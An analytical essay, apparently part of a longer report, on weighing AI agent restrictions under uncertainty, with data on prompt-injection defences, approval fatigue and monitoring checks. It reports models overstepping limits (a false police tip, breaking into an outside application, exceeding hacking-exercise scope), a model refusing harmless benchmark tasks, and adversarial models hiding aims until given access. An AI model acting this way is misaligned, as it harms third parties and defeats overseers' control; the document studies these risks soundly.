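A simple way to build a set of priors is to start with one and let a fraction ε of the probability go anywhere. The lowest expected payoff of a design is then

(1 − ε) × (expected payoff under the prior) + ε × (worst payoff).

This is the Bayesian rule at ε = 0 and maximin at ε = 1. Anderson and Zachary describe the same progression more generally. A planner can narrow the set of allowed probabilities to a single prior or widen it until only the worst scenario matters. Dworczak and Smolin's rule for using advice also has this form, with 1 − α in place of ε.

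A company's best estimate of q might be 2 per cent, but it sets ε at 0.1 because it doesn't fully trust the estimate. The adversarial model is the worst case for all three designs, so the company acts as if q were 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1, or 11.8 per cent, and gates the agent. It would seal the agent only if ε were above about 0.54.

The rule can be more pessimistic than any single value of q when different models threaten different designs. If one adversarial model could fool only the human reviewers and another could fool only the automatic test, the company would judge gated access against the first model and sealed access against the second, even though it can have only one of them.

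A range can also give a barely credible prior as much influence as a well-supported one. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) addresses this by attaching a weight to each prior, so a company could keep a q of 20 per cent in its range but give it less influence than a q of 2 per cent.

### When an unchosen option changes the decision

Suppose the company adds a fourth design, a test-only deployment. The agent works on staged tasks and produces nothing of value, so the payoff is 0 with an aligned or careless model. With an adversarial model the payoff is 60, because the test exposes the model and the company avoids later damage. This raises the best available payoff with an adversarial model from 20 to 60, which changes the regrets.

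| Design | Aligned model | Careless model | Adversarial model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0 | 30 | 960 | 960 |
| Gated access | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Sealed access | 70 | 42 | 40 | 70 |
| Test only | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 |

Sealed access now has the smallest maximum regret, so the company switches to it from gated access, and the loss with an aligned model rises from 20 back to 70. The company switches because of an option it doesn't take, even though gated and sealed access haven't changed.

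This was Chernoff's most serious objection to regret. Luce and Raiffa illustrate it with a doctor who has to say whether a patient has tuberculosis. The doctor first says yes, but changes the diagnosis to "not tubercular" when a nurse points out that "undecided" is also an allowed answer.

Under the other rules, a new option can replace an old one only by being chosen itself. Under maximin, sealed access stays ahead, since the test-only option guarantees just 0. A Bayesian company would still open access when q is below 1.1 per cent and gate the agent above that, but it would switch to test only, with an expected payoff of 60q, once q passed about 49 per cent. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same contrast with an example in which removing one of three tied options breaks the tie between the other two for someone minimising regret. This could not happen under Gilboa and Schmeidler's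 rule.

Sealed access is also a poor choice in this example. Compared one at a time with gated access and test only, it has the larger maximum regret both times, 50 against 40 and 40 against 30. Tossing a coin between gated access and test only would give expected payoffs of 40, 35 and 20, compared with 30, 28 and 20 for sealed access. The company would therefore be picking a design that does worse in two cases, and no better in the third, than a random choice between two designs it rejected.

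Luce and Raiffa show that comparing designs only in pairs by their maximum regret can produce a cycle. In their example of three options, where the lower maximum regret wins, the first beats the second by 5 to 10, the second beats the third by 6 to 8, and the third beats the first by 5 to 9.

Splitting the work helps more. If the company has many separate billing systems and the payoffs scale with the number of systems, it can use different designs for different systems. With the original three designs, the company minimises its maximum regret by gating seven-ninths of the systems and sealing the rest, for a maximum of 31 units instead of 40. If the test-only design is also available, the company does best on this measure by gating five-eighths, using test-only on the rest and sealing none, for a maximum of 50. Adding the option still changes the answer, but only moderately.

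#### What regret's defenders reply

Defenders of minimising regret accept that the choice between two designs can depend on which other options are available, but they disagree about when it should. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this dependence as a sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the decision maker can't reduce to probabilities. Someone who doesn't know the odds judges a design by how far it might fall short of the best available option, and adding an option can increase that shortfall.

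Stoye also gives a set of axioms that only minimax regret satisfies. Under one of these axioms, as Anderson and Zachary describe it, adding an option that isn't better than the best existing option in any scenario can't change the decision unless the decision maker chooses the new option. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition, which it calls independence of never strictly optimal alternatives.

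The axiom doesn't protect the billing company, because the test-only design is the best one for an adversarial model. It does show which added designs to worry about. If exposing an adversarial model were worth 20 or less, adding the test-only design wouldn't change any design's regret. If it were worth between 20 and 50, the addition would increase the regret of gated access without changing the company's choice. Between 50 and 120, the company would switch to sealed access, and above 120 it would choose the test-only design.

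Another reply is that a longer menu sometimes carries information. Luce and Raiffa imagine a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon, hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, which he detests, and switches to steak. He has learned that the restaurant is probably good enough to trust with a steak. Similarly, if the company's security team proposed the test because it had seen something suspicious, the company would have reason to be more cautious. But a Bayesian would also raise q and become more cautious, so this reply doesn't favour minimising regret over maximising expected value.

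Anderson and Zachary are more worried about manipulation. When firms propose the projects a planner will choose from, a firm could add a proposal it doesn't expect to win to shift the regrets of the others. A security team that preferred sealed access could do the same by putting the test on the list. So a company that minimises regret needs to settle which designs are real candidates before anyone calculates the regrets.

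### What each rule gives up

None of the rules satisfies every condition that seems reasonable. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the rules by their axioms, and Luce and Raiffa summarise the results. Milnor's version of the Bayesian rule gives every state the same probability. The rules differ on these four conditions.

| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz rule | Minimax regret |
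|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option never changes the ranking of the old ones | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Listing the same state twice changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good options is as good as either | yes | yes | no | yes |

The insurer's payment was an example of the second condition. The third condition is a problem for anyone who tries to avoid choosing a prior by treating all models as equally likely. If the list has one aligned, one careless and one adversarial model, q is one-third and the company gates the agent. If someone splits the adversarial model into ten varieties with identical payoffs, q rises to ten-twelfths and the company seals the agent. A Bayesian with a considered prior avoids this by dividing the adversarial model's original probability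 among the ten varieties, but then has to explain where that probability came from.

Luce and Raiffa also warn against choosing from such a table by majority vote among the rules. In one of their examples, a majority of three rules ranks the first option above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

### Can evidence settle the probability?

Critics of the Bayesian rule accept that the company could name a value for q but doubt that the number would mean much. Luce and Raiffa describe eliciting such a value by offering someone a choice between a prize if a given state is true and the same prize in a lottery with known odds, then adjusting the odds until the person is indifferent between the two. Some critics reply that people who could forget their earlier answers and start again might give quite different probabilities. If an AI model hides its aims well, there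 might also never be grounds to settle the bet.

The same difficulty affects evidence from the agent's work. Suppose the company starts with q at 20 per cent and watches the agent under gated access. If an adversarial model would look adversarial on 1 per cent of tasks, and other models never would, q falls below the break-even point of 1.1 per cent by Bayes' rule after 308 clean tasks. But if an adversarial model would behave perfectly until it had open access, q would stay at 20 per cent however many clean tasks the company saw, and opening access would lower the expected payoff from 58 to −110.

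A Bayesian can answer that the company should put a probability on such behaviour as well. If it thinks half of adversarial models could hide perfectly, 308 clean tasks bring q down to about 12 per cent. Further clean tasks barely lower it, because the models that could slip are already nearly ruled out. If q starts at 20 per cent, no clean record, however long, justifies open access unless fewer than 1 in 22 adversarial models could hide perfectly. If q starts at 2 per cent, that limit rises to about 56 per cent. The answer depends heavily on the share of adversarial models the company thinks could hide perfectly, which it can't judge from the clean record.

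A planner who avoids probabilities still has to make that kind of judgement. Anderson and Zachary point out that a planner using a minimax rule often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. When a design consists of n adjustable quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner has listed. A single model determined the billing company's maximin choice. A clean record has no effect on that choice unless it persuades the company to drop the adversarial model from the threat set. This was Savage's complaint about ignoring evidence.

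Economists meet the same problem when data give only a range for a policy's effect, and *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* (2025) focuses on minimax regret for such cases. The billing company can similarly check which designs do well across the values of q that it can't rule out. Gated access has the highest expected payoff at every q between 2 and 20 per cent, so its regret is zero throughout that range. The menu problem disappears as well, because the test-only design overtakes gated access only when q is near one half.

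The result is least secure at the bottom of the range, where it depends on how the company divides the remaining probability between aligned and careless models. If the company were sure that every non-adversarial model is aligned, the break-even point for open access would rise from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. Open access would then be ahead of gated access by 2 units (80 to 78) at q = 2 per cent, and behind by 160 at q = 20 per cent.

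## What have restrictions cost AI agents in practice?

The billing company's payoffs were invented, but researchers have measured how restrictions affect real agents. Restricted agents completed between about 4 per cent and nearly 90 per cent fewer tasks than unrestricted ones, and both figures come from the same defence.

Most of these measurements concern a single threat, prompt injection. An agent reads emails, web pages and files that strangers have written, and a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from those a stranger has planted in that material. These measurements therefore cover a model that behaves well until an outsider hijacks it, but not a model with harmful aims of its own.

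### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Since the address came from an email, the interpreter sends the reminder only if the user already trusts that address, and otherwise asks the user. The design guarantees that text hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the email.

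The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in email, banking, travel and messaging, and 949 runs in which the same kind of task comes with a planted attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) gives CaMeL's published result as 77 per cent of tasks solved, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. CaMeL therefore loses 7 percentage points when there is no attack, or 8 per cent of the tasks the undefended agent solves.

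CaMeL also uses more computing. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's own figures of about 2.8 times the input and 2.7 times the output tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 and an attempt costs the unrestricted agent $1 in tokens. After token costs, the unrestricted agent earns an average of $7.40 per attempt and CaMeL about $4.90, a loss of 34 per cent rather than 8. If the unrestricted agent's tokens cost 10 cents, the loss is about 11 per cent.

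The overhead was larger with small models. *CapLite* (2026) reports 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for the undefended agent. The paper's own defence blocked every attack in the same tests and was as useful as CaMeL while using 17,100 tokens, so a defence doesn't necessarily require extra computing.

Later tests have mostly found that CaMeL loses more work than the 8 per cent originally reported. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared CaMeL's published result for one model, GPT-4o, with their own run of the undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues re-ran CaMeL on three models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and protected each agent with CaMeL.

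| Test | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Share of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 35% |
| Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 54% |
| Hempel and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% | 54% |
| Hempel and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% | 26.5% | 11% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 51% |
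| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 15% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 7% |

The last row leaves out 52 of the 97 tasks because Claude Fable 5 refused them, even though they were harmless. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect the model recognised the benchmark as one built around attacks. With so few tasks, most of their percentages are uncertain by 6 to 10 points either way. In another re-run, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL's released code completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

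### Why the estimates differ so much

The loss depends partly on how strong the model is. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points across all five models and 13.4 points across the two strongest. The trend is loose, since one of those two, Claude Fable 5, lost 21.4 points, slightly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

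Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL has to commit to a plan before it sees any data, and some tasks need a step that nobody could have foreseen. An unrestricted agent that opens a file and finds a reference to a second file can fetch the second file. A planner in robust optimisation who must choose before learning the coefficients has the same disadvantage, which grows with the number of things that might turn up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. Their plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches per task, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models, although some small models did better with the imposed planning than without it.

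How much usefulness an agent loses depends as much on the rules an organisation chooses as on the system that enforces them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two sets of rules on one enforcement system. Both kept successful attacks below 1 per cent, but the agent completed 62.5 per cent of harmless tasks under one and 33.2 per cent under the other. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) re-ran CaMeL and found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks stopped every attack but sharply reduced the work completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without such checks, so the losses they measured come from the planning restriction alone.

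The 4 and 90 per cent figures are both for Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Singh and Srinivasa report that it reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent. For AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Hempel and colleagues reproduce published figures of 53.3 per cent without a defence and 6.7 per cent with Progent. Both tests used GPT-4o. Some of the gap may come from approvals, which the first test granted automatically, but rules that suit predictable tasks can plainly cause far more failures on tasks whose steps emerge along the way.

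In a small experiment, Singh and Srinivasa ran a coding agent in a sandbox with no network access and gave it 12 harmless tasks, twice each. It completed 12 of the 24 runs, and every failure was on a task that required an upload. None of the attacks they tried in the sandbox did any harm. When they let a separate program deliver requests to approved addresses, the uploads worked, but so did some of the attacks. Because the sandbox only blocked tasks that needed the network, the average loss of half is a poor guide to how much work any particular company would lose.

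### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the reported losses from deterministic defences like CaMeL at up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, but they think the comparison is uneven. The restricted agent fails whenever it reaches an action the rules forbid, because nobody is there to approve an exception, while the undefended agent acts as if someone had approved everything. A company worried about prompt injection would instead make the undefended agent ask before each consequential action, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

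They therefore propose measuring autonomy alongside task completion. One measure, the human-in-the-loop load, counts the approvals an agent needs in the tasks it completes. The other, TCR@k, is the share of tasks it completes with no more than k approvals each. TCR@0 describes an agent working unattended, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate with unlimited approvals. They compared four agents on AgentDojo, all using the model o3-mini:

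| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals (TCR@0) | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when its rules can't clear an action | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Also hides untrusted data from the planner (FIDES) | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Also plans around the rules (Prudentia) | 59.1% | about 17 |

On this measure the restrictions increase usefulness, because an unattended agent does more than twice as much work with them as without them. Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, needs fewer approvals partly because it asks about information instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate steps.

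CaMeL's 8 per cent loss and Prudentia's gain are consistent because they are measured against different baselines. Restrictions reduce the work an agent does if the company would otherwise let it run freely, but they can increase it if a person would otherwise have to approve each action.

But Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy only by how often the agent has to ask, and they assume the person would approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones. They warn that people who face frequent prompts may start approving without looking.

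### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed.

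In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The check blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases, and the reverse happened in 6.

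The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. The automated check did as well late in a session as it did early on.

It is unclear how far this applies to working programmers. The testers may have been less careful because they had no code of their own at stake, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These sessions weren't a random sample, and a model graded them.

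Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. If users caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, they would answer about 7,400 prompts for each one they stopped. Restricting an agent to approved actions can protect very little, even if it seems strict.

#### Errors of the automated check

Automated checks also block some ordinary work by mistake. An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a two-stage design in which a fast first stage checks each action and errs towards blocking it, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged.

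| Version of the check | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An overreaching action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a request to tidy up. Adding the second stage cut interruptions to ordinary work to about one-twentieth of their previous level, and Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange. After a mistaken block, the agent usually needs only one retry because it looks for another way to do the task.

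The 17 per cent figure is based on about nine misses, so with the usual margin of error the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic calls the check a substantial improvement for someone who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The later test suggests that few people still review that carefully after their fiftieth prompt.

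#### Gains in output

Users at business customers that adopted auto mode shipped about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, people who stayed with manual prompts shipped a fifth less than they could have, in exchange for stopping perhaps one dangerous command in seven.

Switching probably didn't cause all of the difference in code changes, because programmers chose whether to switch, and those who already gave Claude the most work had the most reason to. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes. All of these figures come from the company that sells the product.

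*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026), which Anthropic also published, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. It also reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that auto mode's check on actions is effective. But mistaken blocks alone could produce that figure. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, about 10 per cent of sessions with 26 actions each would include a block even if no agent did anything dangerous.

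One Gusto engineer in the article uses auto mode for most work but checks each step by hand when an agent can change live infrastructure. He says he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off, so the prompts gave no protection in those sessions. This matters when deciding how strict a default should be.

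### Comparing the price with the protection

The usefulness lost to a restriction and the harm it prevents can both depend on the model. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, CaMeL reduced GPT-4.1's completed work by about 40 points and the success rate of attacks on it from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completed work by about 13 points, but none of the 949 attacks on that model succeeded even without it.

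CaMeL still has some value for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that large-scale testing with attacks that adapt to their target has found every frontier model vulnerable to some degree. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the attacks in AgentDojo and similar benchmarks were weak, and that a simple filter on incoming text cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero. Such benchmarks therefore don't measure how much a guarantee protects against attacks nobody has tried.

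A rough calculation can still show how bad an attack must be to justify the price. Let f be the share of tasks that come with an attack, and let H be the damage from a successful attack, measured in completed tasks. In Hempel and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1, the undefended agent completed 82.7 per cent of clean tasks and 59.8 per cent of attacked ones, and 47.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL the figures were 38.0, 40.7 and 0.2 per cent. CaMeL is worth having if

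0.468 × f × H > 0.447 × (1 − f) + 0.191 × f.

The left side is the damage avoided, and the right side is the work lost.

| Share of tasks attacked (f) | CaMeL beats no defence if a successful attack costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 completed tasks |
| 1% | 95 completed tasks |
| 0.1% | 955 completed tasks |

One attack could plausibly cause a loss equal to the value of 95 tasks if the agent handles bank payments, but probably not if it sorts a reading list.

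The choice also depends on the alternatives. Kairos, Hempel and colleagues' own system, monitors an agent from outside. It allows actions that its rules can clear and holds doubtful ones for a second model to release or refuse later, while the agent carries on. It completed 85.1 per cent of clean tasks and 69.5 per cent of attacked ones, and 2.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. All three results are better than with no defence. If 1 per cent of tasks come with an attack, a company should prefer CaMeL to Kairos only if the harm from a successful attack outweighs the value of about 1,900 completed tasks. As with the billing company's move from gated to sealed access, the last part of the protection loses by far the most useful work.

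However, the 2.7 per cent was observed in a single run and is not guaranteed to hold. When an attacker kept adjusting the attacks, 8.8 per cent succeeded, though that test used a different benchmark and a weaker model. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1 per cent. This is Shlegeris's argument about optimisation, and it is strongest where one successful attack would be ruinous.

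### How close the tests come to a hostile model

The guarantees of CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the planning model can be trusted. If that model were misaligned, it could write a harmful plan without an outsider's help, and hiding emails from it would not prevent that.

Anthropic's threat list for auto mode is wider, covering overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. But the company tuned the check to the first two, because it had examples of those, and said it didn't see misaligned models in practice. For a harsher test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Unlike these prewritten attacks, a model trying to do harm could choose its moment and learn from each refusal,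 so neither the 7 per cent nor the 89 per cent from the tester study is a bound on what it could achieve.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports what it calls a compromised-model evaluation. In 609 pairs of tasks and attacks, the test inserts the harmful tool call directly, as if the model had already decided to make it, and records whether the surrounding controls stop it. The result therefore doesn't depend on the model behaving well. But the benchmark supplies the harmful call, so the test doesn't include a model planning how to get past the controls.

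Kairos is the only one of these systems whose designers assume a fully adversarial agent for part of their guarantee. Whatever the agent's motives, its actions can't take effect outside its environment until the monitor releases them. Hempel and colleagues also measured a strict version that refuses every action its rules can't clear. It completed 42.7 per cent of harmless tasks, 48 per cent fewer than the undefended agent did.

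That is a large loss for rules that clear 83 per cent of harmless actions on their own, but a task usually needs several actions, and one refusal can make it fail. If each action independently had an 83 per cent chance of being cleared, a task with four actions would have all of them cleared only 47 per cent of the time.

Holding doubtful actions for a second opinion recovered all of the lost work, with no measurable increase in successful attacks. But those attacks came from outsiders, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise where its data came from. If it does, they guarantee only that the monitor checks every action, not that it judges each one correctly. Nobody in these studies gave the agent's job to a model that was trying to do harm and choosing when. There is therefore still no measurement to compare with the billing company's loss of 20 units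 under gated access with such a model.

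## When does guarding against the worst case cost too much?

Without measurements of a hostile model at work, a company has to judge from the stakes how much usefulness to give up. A guarantee is most likely to be worth the lost usefulness if the possible harm is large and irreversible, the model can search for the weakest point in the design, and the company couldn't correct its mistake afterwards. If damage is small and easy to repair, and failures show up quickly, the company will usually do better with a looser design that it tightens when something goes wrong.

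### Harm, search and delay

In an invented example, a strict design loses $100 of useful work a day compared with a looser one, or $36,500 a year. The looser design has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw through which the agent does $1,000 of damage a day. Once the company notices, it switches to the strict design for the rest of the year.

| If the flaw exists, when does the company notice? | Expected loss from the looser design |
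|---|---|
| After 1 day | $3,740 |
| After 72 days | $10,130 |
| Never | $36,500 |
| After 1 day, but with a further $1 million of irreversible damage | $103,740 |

The looser design is better when the company can stop the damage, unless the flaw goes unnoticed all year. But when the loss is irreversible, the strict design is better no matter how quickly the company notices the flaw.

A 72-day delay before discovery is realistic. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026). The tip had gone to spam, so the delay did little harm.

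Searching many systems makes an agent likely to find even a rare weakness. If one system in 9,000 has a weakness that an agent can exploit, an agent that strays into a single system at random will almost never find it, but one that tries 9,000 systems has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Fortune (2026) describes an incident on this scale, in which an internal Anthropic research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. The model wasn't hostile. Its instructions described the exercise as a simulation, and it stopped when it concluded the system wasn't part of the exercise. But none of the organisations affected by this and two related incidents had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

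Some agents, at the other extreme, draft replies for a person to edit, or work on a copy of a program whose earlier versions the company keeps. A bad draft wastes a few minutes, and an agent looking for ways to do harm would find few. Checking every step could easily take more time than the errors would waste.

### A loss without a limit

These comparisons assume that the worst damage can be estimated. Without an estimate, the usual decision rules stop being useful. Leaving the agent switched off has a value of zero, so if an adversarial model could do unlimited damage under every design, maximin would rule out all of them, however much good work the agent would otherwise do.

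Maximising expected value leads to the same place. Let G be the average payoff if the model isn't adversarial, q the probability that it is, and B the damage an adversarial model would then do. Deployment is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × G > q × B.

Under gated access in the billing example, G is 78. At q = 2 per cent, the company could accept damage of up to 3,822 units, and at one in a million it could accept about 78 million. If the damage B has no limit, no value of q above zero is small enough to justify accepting the risk.

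The expected loss from accidents can be finite even if there is no limit on the size of a loss, because very large losses may be very rare. It is finite if each doubling of the loss makes it a quarter as likely, but infinite if each doubling only makes it half as likely. An adversarial model wouldn't leave the size of the loss to chance, so the company can't count on large losses being rare.

If losses are unlimited, the company also can't rank its designs. Open and gated access would both have an expected payoff of minus infinity, even if a disaster were a thousand times more likely under open access. If leaving the agent off also carried a tiny chance of unlimited loss, perhaps because a competitor's agent could cause the same disaster, the company couldn't rank deployment against doing nothing either.

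The company therefore needs to limit the possible damage before it calculates anything. It might give a purchasing agent a prepaid account with $500, or keep backups that an agent has no permission to delete. Some harms, such as publishing a secret, may be impossible to limit once an agent has the permission that allows them, and in those cases the company has a good reason to withhold it.

A company can't lose more than it owns, but that is a poor limit to set on the worst-case loss because other people bear the rest of the damage. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to think guarantees cost too much.

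### Two companies that chose caution

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the draft's single overriding objective is that humans must keep meaningful control over AI. Microsoft isn't yet training models on the draft but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

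Read literally, an objective that overrides all others, including capability, would justify giving up any amount of useful work for the slightest gain in control. The word "meaningful" allows a more workable reading, in which control has to reach some threshold and designers choose the most useful design that reaches it. The strict ranking makes most sense if losing control could do unlimited harm. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the draft's aim as control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody can say with much confidence how much harm losing control of such AI could do.

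The code sets rules for how models should behave, including that they must not try to evade human oversight. A misaligned model might ignore these rules, so the code doesn't provide the kind of guarantee a spending limit does. Microsoft would still need restrictions outside the model.

Anthropic imposed such a restriction in October 2026, when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until further notice after its models had acted on real websites in ways it hadn't intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says these cases had "minimal real-world impact", so the company accepted a loss of usefulness after fairly slight harm. Some tests need the live web, and without them Anthropic will learn less about how its models behave there.

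The decision is still easy to defend. The harm could fall on outsiders who had agreed to nothing, and the police tip showed that it might go unnoticed for months. Unintended actions were also frequent in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

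Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent. At that rate, a tester who maximised expected value instead of guarding against the worst case might also disconnect the model. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the exercise rewarded hacking and the model ran without its usual safeguards against it.

Such caution has so far been selective. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither is stopping altogether.

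### When a robust model is not worth building

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies would lose more than they would gain by making their models robust. They study systems such as fraud detectors and spam filters, which an attacker may try to fool with specially crafted inputs. A robust model resists such inputs but usually makes more mistakes on ordinary ones.

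Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model. In their equation, the robust model handles attacks as accurately as anything else. It therefore gains A − z on each attack and loses z on each ordinary input, and if all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

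p(A − z) = (1 − p)z, which simplifies to z = A × p.

If the normal model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth building. The errors it prevents must also save enough to cover its extra training cost, because training it can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. If it were half a percentage point less accurate than the normal model, it would be worth building only if an error cost at least 222 times the extra training cost per prediction.

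The assumption that all errors cost the same has a large effect. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but may not recover money that a fraudster has already moved abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives a break-even point of z = kAp/(1 − p + kp). The table shows the lowest accuracy at which the robust model would be worth using, leaving out training costs.

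| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary error | Attacks are 1% of inputs | Attacks are 0.1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.05% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 47.3% | 86.4% |

When attacks do serious damage, the argument against robust models depends on attacks being rare or on ways to stop them that sacrifice less. Raff and colleagues give reasons to expect both. They sort attacks into nine types by the attacker's aim and knowledge, and judge only two realistic for an average company. In both, an outsider with limited knowledge of the model crafts inputs to fool it. More ambitious attackers often have easier options than attacking the model. For instance, someone able to alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily alter the patient's record.

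Changing the system around the model often protects against attacks with less loss of usefulness. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million. They propose registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys, which doesn't require better facial recognition. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions to put an upper limit on how common undetected attacks could be. If 300 randomly chosen predictions contain no attacks, the true rate is probably below 1 per cent.

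They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other firms' software. These organizations attract attackers with more resources or more to gain.

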